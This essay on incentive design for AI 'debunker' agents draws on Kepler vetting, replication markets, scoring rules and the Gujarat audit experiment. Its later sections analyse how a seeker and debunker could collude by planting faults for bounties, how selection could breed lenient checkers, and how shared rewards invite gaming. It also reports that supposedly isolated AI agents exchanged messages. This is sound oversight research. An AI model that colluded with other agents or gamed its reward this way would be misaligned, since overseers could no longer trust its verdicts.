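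The choice of standard matters much less for estimating how common planets are. Bryson, Coughlin and colleagues (2020), in *Reliability Correction is Key for Robust Kepler Occurrence Rates*, made new catalogues with stricter and looser thresholds. The catalogues gave conflicting estimates without a correction for reliability, but the estimates agreed after correction for both kinds of error. The looser thresholds added 14 candidates in the range studied, but only five looked plausible when the team inspected the data by eye.

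The score is not the probability that a signal is a planet. Bryson and colleagues found that scores for short-period candidates varied widely, although nearly all of those candidates were reliable. A payer who received such scores instead of probabilities would first have to check what share of claims at each score turned out to be real.

### Real planets that failed

Thompson and colleagues do not break down the rejected simulated planets by test, but their figures allow a rough estimate. The tests that were not automatically tuned, including those on individual dips, eclipsing stars and the source of the light, would together have passed about 90% of the simulated planets. All the tests together passed 85.2%, so about two thirds of the losses came from the first group and the rest from the automatically tuned shape tests. Thompson and colleagues also attribute a small drop in completeness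 at orbital periods just below 90 days to the test for alternating deep and shallow dips, which operates only up to that period.

The Robovetter rejected 44 of 2,279 confirmed planets. It rejected half of the 44 as not transit-like and 16 as eclipsing stars. Twelve of the 44, all with periods under 50 days, failed the comparison with known transit shapes. The team had set the threshold for that comparison to remove long-period noise, but it also removed these short-period planets.

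The program rejected Kepler-10b, a rocky planet that circles its star in less than a day, because an earlier processing step had distorted its transits. Kepler-62f, a small planet in its star's habitable zone (the range of distances at which liquid water could exist on the surface), had only four transits in the data. One fell at the edge of a gap and narrowly failed the test for missing data, and another coincided with too many dips on other stars. That left only two, so the program rejected the planet with a score of zero.

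A few of the 44 may not be planets. Astronomers had confirmed three of them by statistical argument alone, and a new test suggested that their dips came from elsewhere. The Robovetter's disagreement with the accepted results gave astronomers a reason to revisit them. Automatically fining debunkers for contradicting confirmed results would discourage such disagreement.

The program rejected under 2% of confirmed planets but nearly 15% of simulated ones. Confirmed planets are a poor test because most have strong signals and many had already passed earlier versions of the vetting. Testing a debunking agent only on famous discoveries would similarly understate how often it rejects real ones.

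### Kepler-1649c and the rejected pile

The Kepler team expected the Robovetter to make mistakes, so the Kepler False Positive Working Group re-examined the signals it had rejected. JPL's *Earth-Size, Habitable-Zone Planet Found Hidden in Early NASA Kepler Data* (2020) reports that the group found a planet among them, now named Kepler-1649c. It is 1.06 times as wide as Earth and receives about 75% as much light. It takes 19.5 days to orbit its star, a small, dim red dwarf about 300 light-years away. According to JPL, no other planet Kepler found is as similar to Earth in both size and estimated temperature.

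Andrew Vanderburg of the University of Texas at Austin, who led the study, said the team would have missed the planet if it had not checked the algorithm's work by hand. JPL's account leaves out which test the planet failed. That detail would matter to a payer, because a threshold that is slightly too strict needs a different fix from a processing step that distorts the data.

The working group's success depended on having few enough rejects to read. About 4,000 objects of interest had failed, compared with about 28,500 signals in total. Randomly sampling the faint long-period rejects would be a very inefficient way to find lost planets, since in the example above only 23 of about 6,750 rejected signals are real planets, or roughly one in 290. Reviewers do better to start with signals that narrowly failed a single test. The Kepler team made this easier by including rejected signals with scores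 above 0.1 among its objects of interest.

A payer who reads the near misses to recover discoveries still needs some random checks, because planets like Kepler-62f can fail with a score of zero. The random sample shows how often the debunker is confidently wrong.

Planets that reviewers rescue should also stay out of the statistics, because the published completeness describes the program alone. If reviewers add planets by hand without giving simulated planets the same chance of rescue, the combined list's error rates are unknown. For one of their alternative catalogues, Bryson and colleagues instead adjusted the program's thresholds to pass rejects that the working group considered possible planets, then measured that catalogue's error rates from scratch.

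### What an AI debunker could borrow

The most useful practice to copy is publishing both error rates separately for different kinds of claim. The catalogue is 97% reliable overall but only 37% reliable for faint long-period signals. An AI debunker might similarly be excellent at finding gross coding errors and poor at finding subtle instrument faults, so the payer needs to know which kind of claim each error rate covers.

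A payer could also require a graded score and a recorded reason for every rejection, and have people read some of the rejected claims. The same version of the debunker must handle both the tests and the real claims. That was easy for the Robovetter, which follows fixed rules and runs in a few minutes, although some of its inputs took weeks to compute. An AI debunker may behave differently after each update or prompt change, so the payer would have to repeat the tests.

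The Kepler team knew what a transit looks like, which was a large advantage. Most of the Robovetter's tests compare a signal with that expectation, and the simulated planets were built from it. The catalogue still contains none of the confirmed planets that orbit two stars, because the search looked only for regular transits, and theirs change shape and arrive at irregular times. The simulated planets were all regular, so the measured completeness does not reflect this loss. A new law of nature could have a signature that nobody has described, in which case a payer could not inject simulated examples of it.

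Data without real effects are also harder to make when nobody knows what the effect looks like. The Kepler team could invert its data because planets dim their stars, not brighten them. For a claimed relationship between two columns of a dataset, a payer could shuffle one column, since any relationship the seeker then reports must be false. But shuffling also removes some artifacts. If someone had reversed the labels in a column, shuffling would remove the resulting false relationship along with any real one. The debunker would never face that artifact in the test, so its measured error rate would be too low.

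The Robovetter team published its code and thresholds so that other astronomers could adjust them. Telescope noise does not change in response to published thresholds, but a seeker paid for accepted anomalies could learn which artifacts pass and file more of them. A payer should therefore publish the debunker's error rates but keep its thresholds from the seeker, and measure the rates again whenever the seeker changes.

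## Replication markets and paying for verdicts settled later

The Kepler team could grade the Robovetter immediately because it had made the simulated planets itself. To grade a verdict on a real claim, a payer usually has to wait for someone to repeat the experiment, and often nobody does. Since 2012, economists and psychologists have paid people to forecast the results of such replications. The claims were ordinary published findings rather than anomalies, but the forecasters, like debunkers, had to put a probability on a claim before anyone had settled it.

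### Betting on replications

Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues ran two-week markets on 44 psychology studies that other researchers were about to repeat (*Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, 2015). Each trader received $100 to spend on contracts that paid $1 if a study replicated and nothing otherwise, so a price of 60 cents implied a 60% chance of replication. A study counted as replicated if the repeat found a statistically significant effect in the same direction.

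By the time of publication, researchers had finished 41 of the replications, and 16 had succeeded. If a price above 50 cents counts as a forecast of success, the markets were right about 29 of the 41, or 71%. The average answer in a survey taken before trading was right 58% of the time. However, always predicting failure would have been right 61% of the time.

Gordon's doctoral thesis, *Estimating credibility of science claims* (2021), pooled this project with three later ones. Across 103 findings, the markets were right 73% of the time and the surveys 66%. A much cheaper method would have done about as well: predicting that findings with an original p-value of 0.005 or less would replicate and that the rest would not. Of the findings at or below that threshold, 74% replicated, compared with 28% of the rest, so the rule is right between 72% and 74% of the time, whatever the sizes of the two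 groups. Replication Index's *Predicting Replication Outcomes* (2021) makes a similar case for this rule over markets.

SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, tried forecasting on a much larger scale. Two teams forecast whether 3,000 claims from social and behavioural science would replicate. The repliCATS team had groups discuss each claim before giving probabilities. Replication Markets ran surveys and then markets on about 300 claims a month from mid-2019 to mid-2020. According to Gordon's thesis, traders bought "Yes" or "No" shares in a claim, and neither kind paid out if nobody retested the claim. The organisers expected about 100 direct replications, or one claim in thirty.

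The pandemic delayed the replications, and Gordon finished the thesis without any outcomes to test the forecasts against. The results appeared in April 2026, about six years after the forecasts. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the full programme sampled 3,900 papers, of which 1,500 were eligible for replication. Researchers started replications of 198 and completed 164, about 4% of the sample. Roughly half of these (49.3%) succeeded.

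*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody et al., 2026) checked both teams' forecasts against 37 high-powered replications.

| Project | Replications used as a check | Markets right | Other method right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreber and colleagues | 41 | 71% | 58% (survey) |
| Four projects pooled, including the one above | 103 | 73% | 66% (survey) |
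| SCORE | 37 | 73% | 68% (group discussion) |

With only 37 replications, a score of 73% is compatible with a true accuracy from about 57% to 85%. Both SCORE teams also had a median AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.5 for guessing. AUC is the chance that a forecaster ranks a randomly chosen finding that replicated above one that did not, so it measures how well forecasters tell the two apart without depending on a threshold.

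People can therefore forecast replication outcomes moderately well, but not well enough for forecasts to replace replications. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) likewise call the predictions "far from perfect" and consider replication much more informative.

Even a finished replication may not settle a bet, because the verdict can depend on how success is defined. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 definitions of success to their results and got success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. SCORE also changed its definition during the forecasting. For the first five rounds, contracts paid only if researchers tested the claim on newly gathered data, but from the sixth round an existing dataset could also count. A debunker's contract therefore needs to specify what happens if the payer changes the definition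 after the verdict.

### Paying for faults in published papers

The ERROR programme at the University of Bern avoids the wait by paying people to look for errors rather than make forecasts. Its reviewers check the code, statistics and references of influential papers, mostly in psychology. Malte Elson, one of its founders, described the payments in a 2024 article in *Nature*, which Slashdot excerpts. A reviewer earns up to 1,000 Swiss francs for checking a paper, plus a bonus of up to 2,500 francs that grows with the seriousness of any errors. The paper's authors receive 250 francs for their help, and another 250 if the reviewer finds no errors or only minor ones. The programme posted its first review in May 2024 and planned 100 over four years, according to Dementia Researcher's *Cash for catching scientific errors*.

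Others can confirm a coding error within days, so ERROR can pay without waiting for new data. The base fee also pays for careful checks that find nothing. In a replication market, by contrast, a trader who spends a week examining a paper earns nothing unless someone retests the claim.

ERROR also pays for access, which OPERA's critics lacked. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), SCORE found that data were available for only 24% of 600 papers. Its analysts could at least approximately reproduce the results of 91% of papers when they had the original data and code, but only 38% when they had to rebuild the dataset from public sources.

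This access depends on authors agreeing to take part, as The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders* explains. Authors who suspect a serious error in their own work may refuse, and a reward of 500 francs is unlikely to change their minds. The bonus scale also requires a neutral person to judge how serious each error is, because the reviewer gains by exaggerating it and the authors gain by playing it down.

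Checking a paper for errors does not establish whether its claim is true. An error may be harmless, and a paper with flawless code can report a fluke from a small sample. A payer who wants to know whether a claim is real still needs an estimate of the probability that it is, and a way to pay for that estimate.

### Why honest reporting earns the most

Proper scoring rules make honesty the most profitable policy. The Brier rule is the simplest. Let v be the debunker's verdict, and let x be 1 if the claim turns out to be an artifact and 0 if it is real. A one-unit Brier payment is

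1 − (v − x)².

Suppose the debunker privately believes the probability of an artifact is p. Its expected pay is

p[1 − (1 − v)²] + (1 − p)(1 − v²) = 1 − p(1 − p) − (v − p)².

The debunker controls only the last term, which is zero when v equals p and reduces its pay otherwise. If it believes the probability is 0.8 and reports 0.8, it expects to earn 0.84. If it reports 1 to sound decisive, it expects to earn 0.80.

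The logarithmic rule pays ln v if the claim is an artifact and ln(1 − v) if it is real, usually with a constant added so that most payments are positive. Without that constant, expected pay is p ln v + (1 − p) ln(1 − v). Its slope in v is p/v − (1 − p)/(1 − v). This is positive when v is below p and negative when v is above p, so the maximum is again at v = p.

The Brier and logarithmic rules differ most in how they treat overconfidence. If a claim is real, raising the verdict from 0.99 to 0.999 reduces the debunker's pay by only 0.02 units under the Brier rule, but by 2.3 under the logarithmic rule. For a verdict of exactly 1 on a real effect, the logarithmic penalty is infinite, so a payer who uses that rule has to cap verdicts, for instance at 0.99.

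Replication Markets built the logarithmic rule into its trading software. A trader who moved a claim's price from 0.4 to 0.6 gained about 58 points if the claim replicated and lost about 58 if it failed. The rule therefore rewarded each trader for improving on the previous price, not for the whole forecast.

These results assume that the debunker maximises its average pay. Prizes for the top performers break that assumption. In each batch of ten claims, Replication Markets gave $80, $40, $20 and $20 to the four best-scoring survey participants. Someone who needs to beat a crowd has a reason to exaggerate, because a bold forecast that happens to be right wins more often than a cautious one. A developer who tests many debunkers and keeps only the top scorer creates the same incentive, even if each score comes from a proper scoring rule.

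### When 95 claims in 100 are artifacts

About half of the findings in SCORE replicated, so a forecaster who knew nothing and always answered 0.5 would earn 0.75 under the Brier rule, compared with 1 for perfect knowledge. Anomalies are a harder case. If 95% of claims are artifacts, a debunker that answers 0.95 every time without reading anything earns

0.95 × (1 − 0.05²) + 0.05 × (1 − 0.95²) = 0.9525.

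A debunker with perfect knowledge still earns 1, so investigating a claim can add at most 0.0475. If it costs more than that, the debunker does better not to investigate.

A realistic debunker gains even less. In the opening example, the good debunker dismissed 91 of the hundred claims, one of which was real, and accepted nine, four of which were real. If the probability it gives that a claim is not real matches the proportion in each group (0.99 for dismissed claims and 0.56 for accepted ones), it earns 96.8 units. The debunker that read nothing earns 95.25. Finding four of the five discoveries therefore earns about 1.5 extra units.

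The Brier rule is still proper here, so neither debunker gains by misreporting what it believes. But a proper rule does not guarantee that investigating further is worth the effort. The same problem arises in training if the process also penalises long computations, since a small penalty could outweigh the whole reward for investigating.

### Making investigation pay

One remedy is to pay only for improvement on the base rate. The payer subtracts what an answer of 0.95 would have earned, so a debunker who gives that answer without reading the claim always earns zero. The rule stays proper because the debunker's verdict does not affect the amount subtracted. Subtraction alone leaves the incentive to investigate unchanged, since perfect knowledge still earns only 4.75 units more per hundred claims. But the payer no longer spends 95 units on answers given without reading, and can multiply the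 remaining payments by 21 within the same budget.

The base rate has to be set separately for each type of claim. If 99% of one type and 80% of another are artifacts, a debunker could profit from a single base rate of 0.95 just by recognising the type. Replication Markets opened trading at 0.8, 0.4 or 0.3, depending on the original p-value, so a trader who knew only the p-value had little to gain.

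Another remedy is to give more weight to rare outcomes. Suppose the payer multiplies both the payment and the possible loss by 19 whenever a claim turns out to be real, which makes the 5 real effects count as much as the 95 artifacts. The rule then stops being proper for the original question. With a weight of w on real effects, the best verdict is

v = p/[p + w(1 − p)],

so a debunker that believes 0.95 should report 0.5. A payer who takes that 0.5 at face value will follow up far too many claims. The payer can reverse the formula to recover the debunker's belief, but only if the debunker understood the weighting and responded to it correctly.

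The table shows what each debunker earns as a share of the pay for perfect knowledge. The last column shows this share when each debunker gives the verdict that pays it the most.

| Debunker | Plain Brier payment | Improvement on the base rate | Real effects weighted 19 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads nothing | 95% | 0% | 75% |
| Good debunker | 97% | 32% | 89% |
| Perfect knowledge | 100% | 100% | 100% |

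Both remedies make the debunker's income depend on a few claims. When the payer scores against the base rate and multiplies by 21, a debunker earns 19 units for correctly clearing a real effect (a verdict of 0) but 0.05 for correctly dismissing an artifact (a verdict of 1). Even a skilled debunker earns almost nothing from a batch with no real effects.

Adding cases with known answers, such as injected signals, reduces that dependence on luck. If the payer mixes 20 known real effects into the hundred claims, a debunker who reads none of them does best by answering 0.79, which earns 0.835 per claim instead of 0.9525. As with weighting, the debunker's verdicts reflect the altered mix, so the payer has to convert them before using them on the original claims.

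### Waiting for the truth

The forecasters in SCORE had to wait years for their market winnings. Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2020), in *Are replication rates the same across academic fields?*, explain that the organisers would divide the prize money for the initial markets only after the replications were complete. A payer can put a human debunker's fee in escrow until the claim is resolved. But to a debunker who discounts future money at 10% a year, a dollar due in six years is worth 56 cents today. It would work better to pay a modest fee on delivery, as in ERROR, and put a bonus for accuracy in escrow.

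Escrow can also motivate a company that supplies an AI debunker, but it has no effect on the model, which learns from a reward only while someone is training it. If a model had given its verdicts in 2020, its developer would probably have replaced it several times before the replications were published. The late outcomes could still help train a successor if someone had kept the verdicts and the evidence behind them.

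Developers can instead train on old claims whose outcomes they already know. In the *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, a competition that the Center for Open Science launched in 2025, teams receive past replication results and use them to forecast a separate set of claims. In the first round, no model beat the Brier score (average squared error) of 0.25 for uninformed guessing. In the second, nearly all did, and the median AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.66.

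That improvement suggests that feedback helps, although the rounds differed in other ways. The first had 10 teams and 132 claims, and the second had 15 teams and 130 claims, according to the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*. A language model's training data may also include reports of a famous failed replication. If so, the model can recall the answer without learning how to find faults, and its score on old claims will overstate its ability on new ones.

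When outcomes are scarce, developers may use a proxy, a quicker measure they hope will agree with the truth. Rajtmajer and colleagues (2026), in *Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability*, built three AI systems to predict how human experts would assess a claim. According to the Center for Open Science, none was consistently effective at predicting which claims would replicate.

The choice of proxy may not explain that result, but errors in a proxy add to a system's own. Suppose experts are right 70% of the time and a system reproduces their answer 80% of the time, with unrelated errors. The system is then right in 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of cases, but a developer who measures only agreement with the experts will see 80%.

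Interim evidence from the experiment itself can also mislead, as OPERA's short-pulse repeat did. A payer can reduce the damage by scoring the debunker's forecast of each intermediate test without treating that test's result as proof for or against the anomaly.

*RSI for Science*, a position paper on AI systems that improve their own research methods, argues that such a system should get credit only for changes that pass independent tests. It describes these tests as noisy, delayed and costly. A debunker rewarded this way would train more slowly, but its rewards would depend on the truth.

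### Claims that nobody retests

Most claims in SCORE will probably never be resolved, and the resolved ones are not a random sample. Tyner and colleagues chose papers at random, but a replication went ahead only if it was feasible and suitable researchers were available. Psychology papers made up 25% of the eligible papers but 35% of the completed replications. A payer who retested only the claims its debunker accepted would introduce a stronger bias.

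If the payer retests only claims with a verdict below 0.9, for example, the payments no longer guarantee honest verdicts, and whether the verdicts are skewed up or down depends on details that would otherwise be harmless.

- If unresolved claims pay nothing and resolved ones earn the Brier payment, a debunker that believes 0.95 earns nothing by saying so. By reporting 0.89, it gets the claim retested and expects to earn about 0.95.
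- If the payer instead charges the squared error as a fine, a debunker that honestly reports 0.6 expects to lose 0.24. By reporting 0.95, it avoids the retest and loses nothing.
- If the payer treats every unchallenged dismissal as correct, a verdict of 1 on every claim earns the maximum.

Dreber and colleagues suggested a way out, which was to run markets on many studies and choose at random which ones to replicate after trading closes. The payer then has to adjust each payment for the chance of a retest. Suppose a claim has probability r of being retested, and its verdict would earn a score of S. The payer pays S/r if the retest takes place and nothing otherwise. The expected payment is

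r × (S/r) + (1 − r) × 0 = S,

the same as if the payer had retested every claim. This works even if r depends on the verdict, so the payer can retest accepted claims more often than dismissed ones. But every claim must have some chance of selection, and the debunker must not know which ones the draw will pick.

Replication Markets planned a prize pool of about $9,000 for each monthly round, or $30 for each of the 300 claims. Because it expected only ten claims to be resolved, it assigned $900 to each of those. But the organisers did not promise that every claim would have the same chance of being selected for retesting. Traders had limited points, so they did best to concentrate on claims that seemed likely to be retested, which could make the prices of the other claims less informative.

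This method increases the variance of pay, because a few retests determine all of it. At a retest rate of 5%, each resolved claim pays 20 times its score. The table shows the effect on the good debunker's income from a hundred claims.

| What the payer retests | Retests expected | Average pay | Standard deviation from the draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of all claims, full Brier payment | 5 | 96.8 | 43 |
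| 5% of all claims, paying for improvement on the base rate | 5 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| 13.5% of all claims, paying for improvement | About 14 | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| Every accepted claim and 5% of dismissed ones, paying for improvement | About 14 | 1.5 | 0.3 |

With the full Brier payment, chance variation from the draw is much larger than the 1.5 units that separate this debunker from one that reads nothing. Subtracting the base rate helps because very little money then depends on most claims. The scheme in the last row does best because nearly all the remaining money depends on the nine accepted claims, which the payer would want to follow up anyway. The few random retests of dismissed claims are enough to keep the debunker's reports on them honest.

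That last arrangement depends on large, rare fines. The good debunker wrongly dismissed one real effect. If the draw selects that claim, the debunker loses 1.5 units, about as much as it expected to earn from the whole batch. The payer needs to hold a deposit to cover such losses, because a debunker that can't be fined would keep the small gains from confident dismissals and lose nothing on the wrong ones.

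Random retesting also can't test claims about events that can't be repeated, such as a burst of radio waves that never recurs. For those claims, r is zero and no adjustment will help.

### Paying for agreement

Peer prediction is a way to pay forecasters when no outcome is available. In the crudest version, the payer asks several debunkers about the same claim and pays each one for matching another. If they all examine the claim carefully, their answers will tend to agree because they see the same evidence, but they will agree even more often if they all answer "artifact" without examining it.

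Replication Markets awarded its monthly survey prizes using a more sophisticated version called surrogate scoring. As Gordon and colleagues describe it, the method builds a stand-in for the true outcome from other participants' forecasts. It then estimates how often the stand-in is wrong and corrects the score for those errors.

The correction is easiest to see when the stand-in is wrong at a known rate e, whether the claim is real or not. Let S(match) be the Brier payment if the stand-in is correct, and S(opposite) the payment if the reverse is true. The surrogate score is

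[(1 − e) × S(match) − e × S(opposite)]/(1 − 2e).

Suppose e is 0.2 and a debunker gives a verdict of 0.9. If the stand-in verdict is "artifact", the score is (0.8 × 0.99 − 0.2 × 0.19)/0.6, or 1.26. If it is "real", the score is −0.08. When the claim is an artifact, the stand-in is right 80% of the time, so the average score is 0.99. The Brier rule would have paid the same if the truth were known, so the debunker again does best by reporting its honest belief.

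The calculation assumes that the peers' errors are independent given the truth, which fails if they share a mistake. After 2010, many astronomers thought the Lorimer burst was a peryton. If a payer had used them as peers, the stand-in might have been "artifact" 90% of the time, while the scoring formula still assumed an error rate of 0.2.

| Verdict on the real burst | Average surrogate score | Brier payment with the truth known |
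|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (follows the crowd) | 1.12 | 0.19 |
| 0.2 (weighs the beams and the time of day) | 0.26 | 0.96 |

The debunker that studied the evidence most carefully would have earned less than a quarter as much as one that repeated the common view. The payer could not detect the problem from the forecasts alone, because a crowd can be just as confident when it is wrong.

Forecasters in SCORE may have shared a misconception. In 2019, Gordon and colleagues asked participants to predict replication rates for whole fields and awarded $960 in prizes by surrogate scoring. On average, participants expected economics to have the highest rate, at 58%, and psychology and education the lowest, at 42%. In the replications that Tyner and colleagues completed, education had the highest rate, at 63%, and economics the lowest, at 42.5%. These rates rest on only 13 papers in education and 24 in economics,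 so the differences between fields could easily be chance. But if the forecasters did share a misconception, the scoring method could not detect it, and the prizes rewarded it.

AI debunkers are especially likely to share mistakes if they are copies of one model. If several of them gave the textbook answer despite contrary data, as Zhang and Li's agents sometimes did, surrogate scoring would pay them and penalise any agent that followed the data. Using different models and giving each one different evidence would help, but a payer can measure the remaining shared error only by retesting some claims on which the debunkers agree.

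## Pollution audits in Gujarat and collusion between checker and checked

The people who forecast replications gained nothing by pleasing the scientists whose work they judged. A debunker that keeps reviewing the same seeker's claims may be less independent, and the two may collude. An experiment with pollution auditors in India measured how badly a checker can fail when its income depends on the party it checks, and how much changing the rules can fix this.

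### Auditors chosen by the plants

From 1996, many of the more polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to file a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid an audit firm, which visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the state regulator. The regulator could revoke a firm's licence for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But the regulator thought the reports too unreliable to use and barely read them.

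Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were therefore probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator. It covered all 473 plants subject to the audit rule in two industrial regions. A random draw put 233 plants under new rules, and the other 240 kept the old system.

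Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of a recheck but not which readings the colleges would repeat. If the colleges chose each reading independently, an auditor who took ten readings had an 89% chance of having at least one repeated.

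In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. The published formula averages the signed differences across pollutants, so an auditor who overstated one pollutant and understated another could look accurate. If a debunker were scored this way, its false dismissals could offset its false alarms.

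### Reported and true pollution

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants still audited under the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in chimney gas, but in the rechecks 59% did. Auditors had placed 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, a range that shows compliance without looking suspiciously good. In the rechecks, 19% of plants fell in that range.

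Across all pollutants, about 56% of the rechecked readings met the limit, compared with about 84% of the auditors' readings. The new rules cut this gap from 29 percentage points to about 5. Some false reporting continued, as auditors still placed 39% of plants just under the particle limit, while the rechecks found 14% there.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself and found that auditors were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from using better auditors. A payer therefore can't test a checker's honesty under one set of incentives and assume it will hold under another.

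The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules, with a standard error of 0.10. That estimate depends partly on a few extreme readings, and it falls to 0.11 if the top 1% are capped. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Penalties explain this pattern, because the regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 50% over. The results suggest that an honest debunker could improve a seeker's work, provided the payer acts on the verdicts.

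The experiment tested all the changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. The bonuses began a year after the other changes, and reported pollution then rose by 0.26 standard deviations, with no similar rise at plants under the old system. This is reasonable evidence that the bonuses helped, but weaker than a randomized comparison would have been.

### A supervisor who can be bought

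In a model published in 1986, the economist Jean Tirole had explained why such arrangements fail. An earlier version, *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), gives a simple example. A worker makes parts, some of them faulty. The owner cannot see the faults in time to base anyone's pay on them, so the owner hires a supervisor to inspect a sample and report the number of faulty parts. The owner would like to reduce the worker's pay for each fault, to encourage care.

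If the worker and supervisor cannot make a private deal, the owner can pay the supervisor a fixed wage, which gives the supervisor no reason to lie. But suppose they can make a deal, and each reported fault costs the worker 10 units. The worker would pay up to 10 to keep a fault out of the report, and a supervisor on a fixed wage gains from accepting any bribe. In Tirole's example, the supervisor then becomes useless, and the owner does better not to hire one.

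The owner could pay the supervisor for each fault reported. A payment of 6 is too low, because hiding the fault still saves the pair 4. A payment of 15 is too high, because the worker can make a faulty part on purpose, lose 10, and share the supervisor's 15. Only a payment of exactly 10 removes both temptations. But the supervisor then gains whatever the worker loses, so the pair's total income is the same whatever the report contains, and the worker can take less care at no cost to the pair.

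The owner therefore needs some information that the pair does not control. Tirole notes that if the owner can observe an outcome related to the true quality, such as customers' later complaints, the owner can tie the supervisor's pay to it, which makes supervision worthwhile again. The rechecks in Gujarat provided this kind of information.

Tirole expects most hidden transfers to take some form other than money. He cites studies by the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen often sided with their workers and gave managers little reliable information. Long relationships make such favours easier to return, and he thinks this helps explain why organisations bring in outside consultants and move officials around. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, add that the worker may pay the supervisor to stop inspecting rather than to hide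 findings. The supervisor then has nothing to hide, so a search for suppressed findings would turn up none.

### The price of a planted fault

In an AI system, the seeker corresponds to the worker and the debunker to the supervisor. The OPERA case seemed to support paying a debunker a bounty for each fault it finds, but that bounty also gives the seeker and debunker a reason to produce faults.

Suppose the payer gives the seeker a units for each claim it files and the debunker b units for each claim it debunks. The seeker can file a claim with a fault that the debunker will easily find. If planting and finding the fault costs the pair k units, together they gain

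a + b − k,

so the scheme is profitable whenever k is less than a + b. The payer spends a + b and learns nothing about the world, even though the fault is real and the debunker's verdict is correct.

The cost k may be close to zero or negative, because leaving a fault in is usually less work than removing it. A seeker that skips its own quality checks saves effort and gives the debunker easy cases. Both agents gain directly, so neither has to pay or communicate with the other.

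The table shows what one planted fault earns under four payment rules, with a = 1, b = 2, k = 0.1 and the seeker bearing the cost.

| Rule | Seeker | Debunker | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeker earns 1 per claim, debunker 2 per debunk | 0.9 | 2 | 2.9 |
| Seeker earns nothing for a debunked claim | −0.1 | 2 | 1.9 |
| Seeker earns nothing and pays the debunker's 2 units | −2.1 | 2 | −0.1 |
| As above, but with 1 unit added per artifact found and the total split equally | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.9 |

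Under the second rule, the seeker loses slightly by planting a fault, so the debunker would have to compensate it somehow. This makes collusion harder but still leaves the pair 1.9 units to share. Under the third rule, the seeker loses whatever the debunker gains, as in some designs for AI debate. The two payments cancel, so the pair loses the cost of planting the fault.

If the two agents' gains and losses cancel, their pooled reward is zero whoever was right. A developer who gives them a shared reward, in the hope that they will cooperate on finding the truth, therefore has to add something else to reward. In the last row, the developer adds one unit for each artifact found, so both agents gain from a planted fault and neither has to compensate the other. The same can happen if a developer trains a single model to play both roles and rewards it for their combined score. The training would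 then favour whatever raises the total, without any agreement between the agents.

Making the seeker pay for debunked claims has a drawback, because even honestly reported anomalies are mostly artifacts. If 95 claims in 100 are artifacts and each costs the seeker 2 units, the seeker must earn 38 units for each real effect to break even. But if the seeker collects a prize that large as soon as the debunker accepts a claim, the two can gain far more by letting an artifact through than the debunker would earn by exposing it.

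The payer can avoid this by awarding the prize only when an independent resolution confirms the claim. The seeker then has much less to gain from the debunker's approval, but must wait longer for its reward and may never receive one if nobody retests the claim.

### Failing together without a bargain

A debunker can also let a seeker's artifacts through without any bargain between them. In Gujarat, an auditor with a reputation for leniency could expect more work, so auditors had a reason to be lenient even with plants that hadn't asked for it. Similarly, if the team that runs the seeker also chooses the debunker and replaces any version that rejects too many claims, the remaining versions will tend to be lenient, even without any intent to collude.

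Two agents that come from the same model are likely to make the same errors, even with no incentive to collude. Changing their pay would not help, because each is already doing its best.

A payer can partly separate these causes by having the same claims checked again with one thing changed. If the debunker finds more faults when it cannot tell which seeker filed each claim, the problem is probably leniency or a bargain. If it still misses faults that an unrelated model of similar ability finds, a shared error is more likely. To tell leniency from a deliberate bargain, the payer would need evidence of what the agents communicated. The payer should not assume that separate agents cannot communicate, since METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that supposedly isolated AI agents had exchanged messages.

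Shared errors are easy to underestimate because a debunker sees only the faults that the seeker did not remove. Suppose an analysis could contain any of 100 faults, and the seeker and debunker would each catch 80 of them when tested separately. If their errors are independent, the debunker catches 16 of the 20 faults that the seeker misses. If they both miss the same 15 faults, the debunker catches only five of those 20. The debunker's test score is 80% in both cases, so the payer would learn more by testing it only on faults that the seeker has missed.

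### How similar the errors are

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if models had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

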